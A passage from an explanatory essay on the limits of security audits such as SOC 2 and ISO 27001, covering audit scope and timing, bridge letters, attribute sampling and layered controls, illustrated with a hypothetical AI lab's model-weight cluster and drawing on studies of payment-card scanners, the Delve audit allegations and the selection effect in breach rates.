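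This defence works less well for the research network, because Larkfield owns it and no supplier's report covers it. Management might list the network as an exclusion, or customers might have to infer its absence from a description of the API. A server that everyone has forgotten won't be on any list of exclusions. KPMG and Zeltser both advise customers to check whether the audit's boundary matches what they rely on. A customer worried about stolen weights would need to ask Larkfield where it keeps every copy and which of those places the auditor examined.

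Customers could also ask for the AICPA's broader examination, which covers a company's whole cybersecurity programme. According to a comparison with SOC 2 published by the US Department of Labor (2022), management is responsible for all the controls in the programme, including those that suppliers run, and must address them all in its description. That would make it much harder for management to leave out the research network.

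## The period an audit covers: Type I, Type II and the time between reports

Management chooses the dates of a SOC 2 audit as well as its scope. A Type I report covers only one date, so a company that introduces a quarterly access review in July could get a Type I report in August, before anyone has carried out a review.

In a Type II report, the system description and the design of the controls, as well as their operation, must hold up "throughout the specified period", according to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022). DeKock (2024) points out in *What Should the Scope Period Be for My SOC 2 Type 2* that both types require the same controls. A company with a Type II report isn't necessarily harder to attack than one with a Type I report, but its customers have better evidence that it avoids the lapses many intruders exploit.

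### Choosing the window

DeKock, who runs an audit firm, writes that no rule sets the length of the period and that the audited company chooses it, usually three to twelve months. The AICPA suggests at least six months, according to Schneider Downs' *What Should You Consider When Determining SOC Report Testing Period*. Schneider Downs also writes in *What are a few of the most common misconceptions about SOC 2* that a one-month report is possible in theory, but that a company might struggle to find a reputable auditor for it.

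Companies often start with a three-month audit period because a new customer wants a report soon. Most later move to twelve months, according to Schellman's *How to Determine Your SOC Reporting Period & Report Validity* (2024). If a company produced a three-month report every year, DeKock notes, customers might wonder about "the other nine months". They couldn't find out from the audit, because evidence from one period doesn't show that a control operated in another.

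A short window can also miss controls that rarely operate. Schellman describes a company that tests its disaster recovery plan once a year. If the test falls outside a six-month window, the auditor can't count it and may be unable to give a clean opinion, even though the company did nothing wrong. Other controls operate only when something happens. Suppose Larkfield promises to remove engineers' access within a day of their departure, and no engineer leaves during the window. DeKock explains that this isn't an exception, although the auditor notes that the control never had to operate. Larkfield's plan for responding to intruders would also go unused if nobody detected an intruder.

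In *How to choose a monitoring period for SOC 2 Type 2*, the compliance software firm Strike Graph advises customers to start the window once their controls work as intended. This is reasonable, since a company gains little by paying an auditor to document failures it already knows about. But Zeltser warns that companies also have an incentive to time the window to avoid bad periods. Suppose Larkfield moves the weights cluster to a new host in April, leaves several temporary accounts open until June and starts its window in July. The auditor would find the accounts closed, but an attacker who used one in May could still be on the network.

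Schellman recommends that each window start the day after the last one ends. Customers can check this by comparing the dates on successive reports.

### How old the evidence gets

The auditor can't issue a Type II report until the window has closed and the testing is finished. Suppose Larkfield's window runs from January to December, its auditor needs two more months to issue the report, and the next audit follows the same schedule.

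| Date | Event | Age of newest evidence | Age of oldest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January, year 1 | The window opens | – | – |
| 31 December, year 1 | The window closes | 0 months | 12 months |
| 28 February, year 2 | The auditor issues the report | 2 months | 14 months |
| 31 March, year 2 | Management signs a letter about January to March | 3 months | 15 months |
| 30 November, year 2 | A hospital relies on the report to choose Larkfield | 11 months | 23 months |
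| 28 February, year 3 | The next report is due | 14 months | 26 months |

Customers rely on reports of this age. In November 2022, Manjunath A T, an IT compliance auditor at the chip equipment maker Applied Materials, asked an online forum about a supplier's report whose period had ended nearly eight months earlier (*Validity of SOC 2 report*, 2022). One person replied that a Type II report is valid for twelve months. Schellman describes twelve months as a rule of thumb and says the AICPA sets no limit, so customers decide what to accept. The AICPA does limit the use of its SOC logo to twelve months after the date of the report, so Larkfield could display the logo until the last date in the table.

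A faster audit would produce more recent evidence, but possibly less of it. KPMG warns that very short audits can limit how deeply the auditor tests, especially in complex environments.

### Bridge letters

The letter in the table is a bridge letter, in which management states that its controls haven't changed significantly since the last report. Foster-Key and Behl explain in *How bridge letters help mind the gap between audit periods* that auditors don't write, sign or check these letters. The audit firm Linford & Co adds in *What Are Bridge (aka Gap) Letters* that the auditor has tested nothing since the period ended and doesn't know whether the controls have changed.

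No formal guidance limits the period a bridge letter can cover, but Foster-Key and Behl say auditors of financial statements generally won't accept more than three months. In their example, a SOC 2 report ends on 30 September 2025 and a letter covers October to December, the rest of the customer's financial year. Some companies offer the letters only for financial reporting. The software company Salesforce signs them every quarter, but its *SOC 1 Bridge (Gap) Letter* (2026) limits them to its SOC 1 report, which covers controls relevant to customers' financial reporting.

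A bridge letter has some value because managers sign it and would have trouble explaining a false one. If Larkfield had replaced its login system in February, Foster-Key and Behl would recommend an interim report or an earlier audit instead of a bridge letter. But managers can only vouch for what they know. They could honestly sign a bridge letter while an undetected intruder was copying the weights, since no control would have changed.

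### ISO 27001's three-year cycle

An ISO 27001 certificate lasts three years. The certifier makes a surveillance visit in each of the two years after the first audit, then does a recertification audit before the certificate expires, as the certification body Brand Compliance explains in *What is a certification cycle?* The surveillance visits are shorter than the first audit, according to CertBetter's *How Often Are ISO Certification Audits Conducted?*

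Certifiers must carry out at least one audit every calendar year. European Accreditation's *Question 37.12 ISO 17021-1:2015, clause 9.1.3* (2019) considers a recertification audit that slips from 1 December to 15 January. The certifier must treat the delay as exceptional, document the reason and still carry out the audit planned for the new year. The calendar-year rule alone would allow almost two years between audits, with one in early January and the next in late December of the following year.

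Some certifiers issued one-year certificates, partly to stop clients from misusing three-year ones. European Accreditation (2026) ruled that this doesn't conform to the standard, because the certificate must show the three-year cycle. A customer can see from the expiry date how long the certificate can last, but has to ask when the certifier last visited.

### The odds of catching a brief error

Suppose an engineer at Larkfield accidentally turns off the hardware-key requirement on the weights cluster, and a colleague restores it d days later. The error starts at a random point in the year, and the auditor inspects the setting on k evenly spread dates. The inspections are 365/k days apart, so the auditor sees the error only if it starts within the d days before one of them:

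P(caught) ≈ d ÷ (365/k) = k × d / 365

If an error is shorter than the gap between inspections, the chance of catching it is the number of inspections a year times the length of the error in days, divided by 365. With four inspections a year, a seven-day error has a 28/365 chance of being caught, or about 8 per cent. An error that lasts longer than the gap is certain to be caught.

| Length of error | 1 inspection | 4 inspections | 12 inspections | 52 inspections |
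|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.3% | 1% | 3% | 14% |
| 7 days | 2% | 8% | 23% | Almost 100% |
| 30 days | 8% | 33% | 99% | 100% |

Quarterly inspections are therefore reasonably good at finding settings that stay wrong for months, which are also the ones a passing attacker is most likely to find. They are poor at finding brief errors. If an attacker turned off the requirement for one hour at a random time, four inspections would have about a 1 in 2,200 chance of catching it. An attacker who knew the inspection dates could avoid them.

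A screenshot shows a setting at one moment, so twenty screenshots of the same setting taken on one afternoon add little to the first. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* describes tools that replace screenshots and spreadsheets by collecting evidence directly from a company's systems. How much these tools help depends on how often they check, as with continuous monitoring programmes such as FedRAMP's. A tool that reads the setting once a day will catch any error that lasts a full day, but has only a 1 in 24 chance of catching a one-hour change.

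A change log avoids the problem if it records every change to the setting, with the time and the account that made it. An auditor who knows the setting on 1 January and reads every later entry, not just a sample, can work out what the setting was at any moment in the year. A one-hour change is then as visible as a one-month change.

The log also has to be complete. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), based on the Google-owned security firm's investigations in 2025, describes 90 days as a standard period for keeping logs. If Larkfield kept its log for 90 days, an auditor who collected it on 31 December would see no entries from before October. Mandiant also found skilled intruders clearing logs and disguising changes to files. It advises companies to copy log entries immediately to a central store and to set an alert for logs that stop unexpectedly. Both measures would make the change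 log much better evidence, and an auditor could test them.

### How fast intruders arrive and how long they stay

Attackers often start using a flaw before companies can fix it. Mandiant estimates that the mean time to exploit a flaw is minus seven days, or seven days before the patch is released (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). A few very early attacks can pull a mean down, so this doesn't imply that attackers exploit most flaws before a patch exists. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that, of the flaws known to have been exploited, attackers had used about 23 per cent on or before the day of publication in the first half of 2026, down from 29 per cent in 2025. But the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80.

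Prompt patching therefore still closes many flaws in time, and a Type II audit can show whether a company patches on schedule. But the schedule may be too slow. VulnCheck reports that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, now recommends fixing some flaws within three days, such as those attackers are already using. If Larkfield's control allowed thirty days, the company could leave such a flaw open for four weeks without deviating from the control.

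New flaws also appear after the window closes. If a researcher published one on 1 January of year 2 and attackers took the median 80 days to exploit it, attacks would begin in late March. Larkfield's management could still truthfully write in its bridge letter that the controls hadn't changed, and the next audit report would be eleven months away.

Dwell time, the period an intruder goes unnoticed, varies greatly. The median across Mandiant's 2025 investigations was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage it was 122 days, longer than a three-month audit window. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders hidden access to a network, averaged 393 days, so an intruder could enter before a twelve-month window opened and go unnoticed until after it closed. These figures exclude undiscovered intrusions, so the true times may be longer.

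An intruder can stay throughout the audit period without causing a deviation. Mandiant found that some long-term intruders prefer legitimate credentials to custom malware, and hide on network devices that can't run the usual detection software. Kutscher describes intruders who capture passwords passing through such devices. At Larkfield, an intruder could do this while managers approved every real request on time, engineers used their hardware keys and the quarterly reviews took place.

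Some audited controls do make it harder for an intruder to stay for long. In 52 per cent of Mandiant's investigations the organisation found the first signs of the intrusion itself, and an auditor who checks that staff deal with alerts makes such discoveries more likely. An intruder who stays for 122 days will also be there during at least one quarterly access review. The manager should then remove a former employee's account, but will probably renew the access of an engineer who still works on the cluster, even if the intruder is using that engineer's account.

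## How sampling misses rare failures

Larkfield's managers approved 120 access requests during the year. The auditor read 25 of them and found one late approval. He has to generalise from those 25 to the other 95. SOC 2 auditors do this by attribute sampling, which financial auditors also use.

### How attribute sampling works

An attribute is a yes-or-no property of an item, such as whether a manager approved a request before access began. The auditor defines the population, the whole set of items he wants to judge, and decides what counts as a deviation. He then chooses a tolerable deviation rate, the highest rate at which he would still rely on the control. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's sampling standard for audits of listed companies, suggests 5 per cent or less when the sample must supply most of the evidence. If the auditor can also rely on other tests, 10 per cent or more may be reasonable.

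The auditor also chooses a confidence level, usually 90 or 95 per cent. At 90 per cent confidence, a control that failed at the tolerable rate would pass the test at most one time in ten. This does not mean that a control that passes has a 90 per cent chance of working, because that chance also depends on how common bad controls are.

An auditor who wants to allow for some deviations needs a larger sample. GAO (2026), the US government's audit office, publishes a table for a tolerable deviation rate of 5 per cent at 90 per cent confidence. Auditors who use it can accept no deviations in 45 items, one in 78 or two in 105. They generally have to count a selected item as a deviation if the company has lost its record and they can't check the item another way.

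Population size has little effect on how informative a sample is, unless the population is small. A random sample of 45 is about as informative about the deviation rate in 5,000 access requests as in 5 million. This limits the auditor's work, but may leave more than 99 per cent of a large company's items unread.

### Customary sample sizes

AS 2315 leaves the number of items to the auditor's judgement, and audit firms have their own sample-size tables. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed six large firms about their financial audits. The firms typically planned for no deviations, and their settings implied samples of 22 to 59 items under the AICPA's tables. For SOC 2, Linford & Company starts with 25 items when it expects no deviations in a population of 250 or more. It says its tables follow the AICPA's sampling guide.

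For a control that runs on a schedule, the sample depends on how often it runs. The table compares the minimums for HITRUST, a security certification common in American health care, as listed in Wolf & Company's *Successful Sampling for HITRUST Certification*, with one practitioner's figures from Audit Assistant's *What is an appropriate way to select a sample for compliance testing?*

| How often the control runs | Certification minimum | Practitioner's figures |
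|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 1 | 1 |
| Quarterly | 2 | 2 |
| Monthly | 2 | 2 to 4 |
| Weekly | 5 | 10 |
| Daily | 25 | 20 to 40 |
| Many times a day | 25, for 250 or more items | 25 to 60 |

Auditors can test fewer items when the population is small. The HITRUST minimum for 50 to 249 items is 10 per cent, so an auditor could test as few as 12 of Larkfield's 120 requests. *Attribute Sampling* (2011), a guide from the US housing department's inspector general (HUD OIG), suggests testing at least 20 items from a population that size. Larkfield's auditor tested more than either minimum.

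Some auditors pick items haphazardly, choosing records by eye instead of using random numbers. Five of the six firms in the survey allowed this, and only one of those five required a larger sample when auditors did it. Christensen and colleagues mention evidence that auditors may struggle to avoid bias when they choose by eye. For example, an auditor in a hurry might skip the requests with the longest and most confusing histories, which could also be the ones where something went wrong.

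For automated controls, the sample can be a single item. HITRUST (2026) has assessors inspect the setting and then try the control once, since software should do the same thing every time. At Larkfield, the auditor would check that the cluster requires a hardware key and watch one engineer log in. But an administrator may have exempted one account, perhaps for an engineer who lost her key. Watching another engineer log in wouldn't reveal that, so the auditor would need to read the list of exemptions.

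### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a control fails at a rate p. A randomly chosen item is in order with probability 1 − p, and n such items are all in order with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one deviation is therefore:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a control fails in 1 per cent of cases, an auditor who checks a random sample of 25 cases has a 78 per cent chance of finding no failures.

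This formula treats the population as unlimited. In a small one, each item the auditor examines noticeably reduces the number left, so the exact chance is slightly higher. If D of the N items are deviations, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a:

P(at least one) = 1 − C(N − D, n) ÷ C(N, n)

For a single deviation, the chance that a sample includes it is n/N, the sample size divided by the population size. If one of Larkfield's 120 requests was improper, a sample of 25 had a 25/120 chance, or about 21 per cent, of including it.

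An auditor with a clean sample wants to know how high the deviation rate could still be. At 95 per cent confidence, he can rule out any rate that would have produced a clean sample less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest remaining rate solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When a sample contains no failures, the upper limit on the true failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. The AICPA's table, reproduced in McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, gives the same results, with limits of 1.0 per cent for a clean sample of 300 and 0.6 per cent for 500.

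Now suppose Larkfield has grown, and its managers grant access to one system or another 10,000 times a year.

| Sample size | Chance of missing a 1% deviation rate | Upper bound if the sample is clean | Chance of including the only bad grant in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 78% | 11.3% | 0.25% |
| 45 | 64% | 6.4% | 0.45% |
| 60 | 55% | 4.9% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 5% | 1.0% | 3% |
| 9,500 | Almost 0% | 0.01% | 95% |

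The last row uses the exact formula because the sample is nearly the whole population. A clean sample of 60, which the PCAOB gives as acceptable for a tolerable rate of 5 per cent, would still allow about 490 improper grants among the 10,000. The auditor would have to read 9,500 grants to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a single improper one.

Larkfield's actual sample contained one late approval in 25. The best estimate is 4 per cent, or about five late approvals among the 120. By the exact method, the auditor can't rule out as many as 19 at 95 per cent confidence. He accepted the control because the quarterly access review made up for the lapse. Under Linford & Company's approach, he would have extended the sample to 40, then to 60 if he found another deviation, and failed the control after a third.

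Extending a sample gives a bad control more chances to pass. A control that fails 10 per cent of the time has about a 7 per cent chance of showing no failures in a sample of 25, but about a 12 per cent chance of passing with both extensions. GAO tells its auditors not to expand a sample unless they planned to in advance.

### Why one failure matters more in security

Suppose a company with $20 million in revenue makes ten billing errors of $50 in a year. Some are too high and some too low, but even if all ten went the same way, they would total only $500, and the company's accounts would still be fair. The PCAOB also points out that a payment without a recorded approval may still be proper, so errors in the accounts should be rarer than deviations from the controls.

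Most deviations in security are harmless too, as Larkfield's late approval was. But the harm from a bad access grant doesn't depend on how many other grants are good. One forgotten account on the weights cluster could let an attacker copy the entire model, even if the other 9,999 grants were correct.

The formula for an auditor's chances of finding a deviation also applies to an attacker looking for one. Suppose 1 per cent of a large company's accounts belong to people who have left. An auditor who samples 25 accounts has a 22 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. An attacker who tries 500 accounts at random has a 99 per cent chance of reaching at least one. He still needs a working password, and the company may notice the failed logins, but he can spread his attempts over months.

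Rob Joyce, who then led the hacking unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA), told a conference in 2016 that if 97 things pass a penetration test and three obscure ones fail, state attackers will go for those three. Packet Storm's *NSA Hacker Chief Explains How To Keep Him Out Of Your System* reports his remarks. "Don't assume a crack is too small to be noticed," he said. By contrast, a financial auditor who found three deviations in 100 items could still rely on the control if the tolerable rate was 10 per cent.

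Financial auditors already have a partial remedy when they test account balances. Under AS 2315, they should examine every item for which they can't justify accepting some sampling risk, such as one that could make the accounts materially wrong by itself. Christensen and colleagues surveyed six firms, and all of them required or encouraged this for the largest items.

A security auditor could review all the access grants that matter most instead of a random sample. Of Larkfield's 10,000 grants, perhaps 40 let someone access or administer the weights cluster. Reviewing all 40 takes less work than reviewing 60 at random, and is certain to include any bad grant among them. The auditor couldn't generalize the result to the other 9,960, but a customer worried about the weights would learn more from it than from the random sample. An attacker might still start from an ordinary account and work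 his way to the cluster, so the auditor would need to consider such routes when choosing which grants to review.

### Accounts that are missing from the list

Sampling formulas assume that every item could be selected. A forgotten account that isn't on the auditor's list will never be selected, even if he checks every item on the list. The PCAOB makes the same point about unpaid bills. An auditor who samples recorded bills can't find one that nobody recorded, so he has to start from another source, such as later payments, and look for the bill that should match each one.

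Management usually supplies the list from which the sample is drawn, and that list can omit failures even when management is honest. HITRUST warns against using an antivirus program's own console to choose which computers to check for antivirus software. Every computer on the console has the program, so the check can never find one without it. Larkfield's approval software would be an equally poor source for a list of accounts, because it omits any created without a request.

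Auditors therefore check that the population is complete before drawing a sample. HUD's inspector general recommends reconciliation, which means comparing the list with another record. Larkfield's auditor could check a list of servers against the cloud host's invoices, since the host will probably charge for a machine that Larkfield's engineers have forgotten.

This works only if the two records come from different sources. If Larkfield built its server list from the invoices, a perfect match would prove very little, because a spare machine in its own office would be missing from both. Compliance software can introduce a similar error. A query that collects only employees' accounts will leave out the program that loads the model weights. HITRUST requires assessors to check how the company set up such queries or to compare the results with the underlying systems.

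Attackers may have a more complete list of a company's systems than the auditor does. Joyce said that companies know which technologies they meant to use, whereas his unit learned which ones were actually running. An intelligence service that scans a network for months can find servers missing from the inventory. An auditor could also run a scan, but only on known networks within the audit's scope.

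### What a rate is good for

The UK's audit regulator, the FRC, says the purpose of audit sampling is to give auditors a reasonable basis for conclusions about the population from which the sample comes. It is unfair to criticise sampling for missing one item in 10,000, because it was not designed to find items that rare.

Sampling is good at detecting common failures. If a company forgets to remove access for one in five departing employees, a sample of 25 will reveal this 99.6 per cent of the time. A customer can therefore use a clean sample to tell a reasonably disciplined company from a careless one, which matters against attackers who try many companies and break into whichever is easiest. But a customer who takes "no exceptions noted" to mean that there were no exceptions is mistaken, because the auditor checked only a sample.

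Repeating the audit helps only a little with a rare failure. Suppose one bad grant stays among the 10,000 for five years, and each year's auditor draws a fresh random sample of 60. The chance that any of the five finds it is about 3 per cent. If the auditors chose the same items every year, this small gain would disappear. The payment card industry's security standard, as reproduced by WithPCI, includes a warning to assessors about reusing the same sample, because variations in the items outside it could go undetected.

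### Testing every item

Software can now test all 10,000 grants. It matches each account with its approval, compares the dates and flags any account created before its approval or without one. If the bad grant breaks that rule and appears on the list of grants, the software will find it. For controls that leave digital records, this removes sampling error and often costs less than having someone read 60 records by hand.

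Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi (2013), in *The case for process mining in auditing*, propose that auditors use the event logs of a company's business software, which record each step of a transaction. This method, called process mining, lets auditors examine every transaction instead of a sample. Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi (2014) tried it on purchasing data from a large global bank and found problems that the bank's internal auditors had missed: payments without approval, breaches of the bank's own procedures, and cases where one person had carried out steps that the rules assign to different people.

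The bank's results support full testing for any rule that software can check against the log. But the software would pass the bribed manager's approval and the stolen session at Larkfield, as a human auditor would, because both left a normal record. The PCAOB classes such failures under "nonsampling risk", the risk that an auditor reaches the wrong conclusion for reasons other than sample size. Even when examining every item, an auditor may choose an unsuitable test or fail to recognise an error.

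Better rules would catch more. Larkfield could have the software flag managers who approve a person's request and later review that person's access, or accounts that suddenly copy far more data than usual. Either rule might expose the bribed manager's accomplice. But someone has to think of an attack before writing a rule to catch it, and a skilled attacker will try to avoid triggering the rule, for example by copying the weights slowly.

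Full testing also produces false alarms. If the software wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 10,000 grants, someone has to investigate about 100 harmless cases to find the bad one. A company that closes flagged cases in bulk may still miss the bad one, even though it tested every grant. The auditor should therefore check how staff handled the flagged cases, and may need to sample them.

### Several layers of defence

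A company can also accept that some controls will fail and rely on others to stop the attacker. Larkfield has the manager's approval and the hardware key, and it could add an alarm for large transfers out of the cluster. Suppose each of the three failed 11.3 per cent of the time, the most that a clean sample of 25 allows. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together only 0.14 per cent of the time, or about once in 700 attempts, so even modest samples would support a strong conclusion about the three controls together.

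If one cause made all three fail, however, they would fail together 11.3 per cent of the time, and the layers would protect no better than a single control. Sampling each control separately can't distinguish between these cases, because it doesn't show whether the failures fall on the same items. GAO allows auditors to run several tests on a common sample to save effort. At Larkfield, an auditor who followed the same 25 grants through every layer could also see whether the layers fail on the same grants.

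Some controls also protect the company only in combination. Larkfield's hardware key is little use if anyone can register a new key without approval. In such cases, under AS 2315, the auditor treats the controls as a single procedure and counts a deviation from any of them. If approval fails 3 per cent of the time and key registration another 3 per cent, the failure rates add up, and up to 6 per cent of the grants have a gap.

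Even if a sample showed that the layers failed independently, those failures would be ordinary mistakes, whereas an attacker tries to make the layers fail together. Joyce said that state hackers especially want network administrators' passwords. With one administrator's account, an attacker at Larkfield might be able to approve his own access, register his own hardware key and turn off the alarm within an hour, even if those three controls had never failed on the same day before.

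Larkfield can make this harder by putting the layers under different people and systems. Joyce recommended a separate device that records network traffic, with an administrator who reads the logs. An attacker who controlled the cluster wouldn't automatically control that device. To find out whether Larkfield's layers are independent in this way, the auditor would have to ask which accounts can switch off each one, and whether any account can switch off all of them.

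## What the evidence says: insecure systems that passed, and whether audited firms are breached less

Even a careful auditor can miss a rare failure, an excluded server or a bribed manager. Some audits also miss faults they are supposed to find. Researchers have tested this with payment card security audits, where the requirements are specific enough that anyone can build a website that violates them and see who certifies it.

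### Six scanning services and a faulty shop

Businesses that take card payments must meet the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), maintained by a council that the major card brands formed. The largest merchants need an on-site audit. Most online shops only fill in a self-assessment questionnaire and pass a quarterly scan, in which an outside company's software checks the website over the internet for known security flaws.

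Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built an online shop with 35 planted faults and ordered scans from six companies. Six of the faults, such as storing administrators' passwords in plain text, can't be detected from outside. A remote scanner could in principle detect the other 29, and merchants must fix 26 of those to pass. After each scan, the researchers fixed only what the company required, then had the shop scanned again until it passed. The paper identifies the companies by number because their terms forbade naming them.

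| Scanner | On the council's approved list | Price | Faults detected, of 29 | Faults left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| 1 and 4 | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

Scanners 1 and 4 share a row because the cheaper company uses the other's scanning system.

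All six companies certified the shop while it still had serious faults. None noticed that it sent sensitive information, such as login details, over an unencrypted connection. They also missed two login forms that let an attacker enter database commands, a common fault called SQL injection. They had looked for such faults, since each scan sent the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests, but these faults are hard to detect from outside. The researchers also tried four general-purpose website scanners, and only one found one of the two login faults.

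Other faults remained even though the scanners had found them. All six detected that the shop's database was reachable from the internet, which is grounds for failure under the council's guidelines, but only two companies required a fix. Better scanning technology wouldn't solve this problem. Rahaman and colleagues didn't establish why the companies were lenient, but scanning companies are paid by the merchants whose shops they assess.

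Every scan made the shop safer, but the strictest scanning company required 21 repairs and the most lenient required three. The certificate therefore has some value, but how much depends on which company the merchant chooses.

The researchers also ran 17 light tests on 1,203 live shops in 2019. They found at least one violation at 94 per cent of the shops, and 86 per cent had one serious enough that they should have failed. The researchers assumed that most of these shops had passed a scan, since banks require one, but they didn't confirm this, and some banks may not have checked the reports.

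The 86 per cent overstates the share of shops that a criminal could easily rob. The most common serious violation, found at 63 per cent of the shops, was loading program code from other companies' servers without checking that nobody had altered it. An attacker must tamper with that code before they can exploit the violation. Only 5 per cent of the shops exposed their database to the internet, and none of the 1,203 still used the database's default password.

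The council has since updated the card standard, publishing version 4.0 in 2022 and retiring the previous version in March 2024. Since 31 March 2025, merchants with their own payment pages have had to authorise every script on those pages, check its integrity and watch for tampering. This addresses the most common violation from 2019. But the new rules place duties on merchants and don't make it easier to find a faulty login form from outside. The 2019 figures don't measure today's shops or scanners.

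### Delve and the choice of auditor

SOC 2 has the same incentive problem. The company under audit picks the auditor and pays the fee, while the customers who rely on the report have no part in the contract. A company that mainly wants to close a sale will prefer an auditor who is quick, cheap and unlikely to find exceptions. Auditors have reasons to be strict, since they can lose their licences and reputations. But a customer can't easily tell a strict auditor's clean report from a lenient one's.

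Delve, a start-up that had been valued at $300 million, sells software that helps companies prepare for audits. In December 2025, someone anonymously emailed Delve's clients to say that a spreadsheet linking to hundreds of draft audit reports had been open to the public. An employee of one client then analysed the leaked files and, writing in *Delve* under the pseudonym DeepDelver (2026), alleged that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that cooperative audit firms signed them.

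The most quoted figure from the analysis, that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports matched, counts the reports that contain the same sentence about software that scans employees' devices. DeepDelver also found a sentence about infrastructure in 493 reports and an ungrammatical one about security policies in 492, but didn't find 493 identical reports. Shared sentences are weak evidence of fraud. Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* argues that overlapping language is normal because many companies adopt the same standard set of controls.

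The test results are harder to explain this way. The leak included 259 Type II reports, and DeepDelver found the same test procedures and conclusions in all of them. In every one, the auditor was unable to test four controls because nothing had happened to trigger them. According to the reports, none of the 259 companies had a security incident, lost a customer or made a significant change to key staff during the period. Suppose each company had only a 5 per cent chance of such a staff change, independently of the others. The chance that none of them had one would be:

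0.95²⁵⁹ ≈ 0.000002

That is about two in a million. DeepDelver also describes drafts that contained the auditor's verdict before the client had supplied a description of its system. A template can explain why two companies have the same control, but not why an auditor would reach a verdict that early.

Delve denies that it issues reports or fabricates evidence. It says it gives independent, licensed auditors access to the evidence and a draft report, and that they then test the controls and issue the final report. The leaked files were drafts, so a diligent auditor could still have changed them. Customers can bring their own auditor or use one from Delve's network, but according to DeepDelver, more than 99 per cent of recent clients went to one of two firms.

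Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, later conceded part of the criticism, writing in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve removed some audit firms from its network, stopped any automation that touched the auditors' work and offered customers free new audits. Kaushik also said that the leak came from a targeted cyberattack by someone who had bought Delve's service under false pretences, and that the posts mixed fabrications with selective screenshots. A hostile source can still leak genuine documents, so the attacker's motives don't show whether the auditors did their work. By April the start-up programme Y Combinator had dropped Delve from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

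IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if Delve's certifications are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable. LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting applications to AI models, had obtained its certifications through Delve, according to Data Phoenix's *Mercor is the most recent victim of a cyberattack*. Attackers compromised LiteLLM's software and through it reached Mercor, a supplier of training data. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that Mercor also works with Anthropic.

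There is no evidence that the audits were to blame for the breach. A company with an honest SOC 2 report can also suffer a supply-chain attack, in which the intruder tampers with software that others install. LiteLLM has since moved to a competitor of Delve's and announced a new report in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*.

Accounting firms check one another's work through peer review, which is meant to catch poor audits. It could easily have missed copied reports, because a copied report can look sound by itself. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), which doesn't mention Delve, describes the AICPA's response to audit firms that rely too heavily on compliance software. A reviewer who suspects a problem may now compare about five of a firm's SOC 2 reports. Reports with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests don't meet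 the profession's standards. The AICPA also planned, from June 2026, to contact the reviewers of firms with SOC 2 practices.

Comparing reports will catch crude copying, but an auditor who varies the wording and still doesn't test anything will be harder to catch. Customers usually can't make this comparison because they see only one report.

### What outside auditors find

The alternative to an imperfect auditor is often no auditor, and companies that assess themselves do badly. The US Defense Department used to let contractors attest that they met its 110 requirements for protecting sensitive but unclassified information. *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks and Systems* (2019) found that a small group of contractors visited by the Department's Inspector General did not consistently use multifactor authentication, enforce strong passwords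 or fix known vulnerabilities, although their contracts required all of this. The Inspector General didn't choose the contractors at random, so the audit can't give a failure rate for the whole industry. The Department has since created a certification programme in which outside assessors check many contractors.

American health-care organisations also assess themselves. A law called HIPAA requires them to analyse the risks to patients' electronic records, but not to obtain a certificate. The US Department of Health and Human Services examined 166 health-care providers, insurers and similar bodies and 41 of their suppliers for its *2016–2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020). Among those it checked on risk analysis, only 14 per cent of the first group and 17 per cent of the suppliers substantially met the law's requirements.

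Both audits found basic failures of the sort that let ordinary criminals in. The best argument for compulsory audits is that even an outside auditor with no special skill will at least discover that a risk analysis is missing when they ask to see it.

However, the auditors in both cases worked for the government. The contractors and hospitals couldn't replace them with more lenient ones, and the auditors' pay didn't depend on the result. Auditors hired by the company they audit may not find as much. The payment-card scanners found the exposed database, but most let it pass.

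### Are certified firms breached less?

Finding faults is only useful if it leads to fewer break-ins. A lower breach rate among certified firms would not by itself show that audits prevent break-ins, because firms that seek a certificate are probably more careful to begin with.

Suppose careful firms have a 2 per cent chance of a breach each year and careless firms have a 10 per cent chance. Suppose also that a certificate has no effect, and that 80 per cent of certified firms are careful, compared with 30 per cent of uncertified firms.

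Certified: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%

Uncertified: 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.6%

The certified firms would have 53 per cent fewer breaches, even though the certificate did nothing. Statisticians call this a selection effect.

The UK government reports that organisations with the controls in its Cyber Essentials scheme make 92 per cent fewer insurance claims. The scheme has five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, limits on user access and malware protection. In the basic version, a firm answers questions and an outside body reviews the answers. In the "Plus" version, an assessor also tests the firm's systems.

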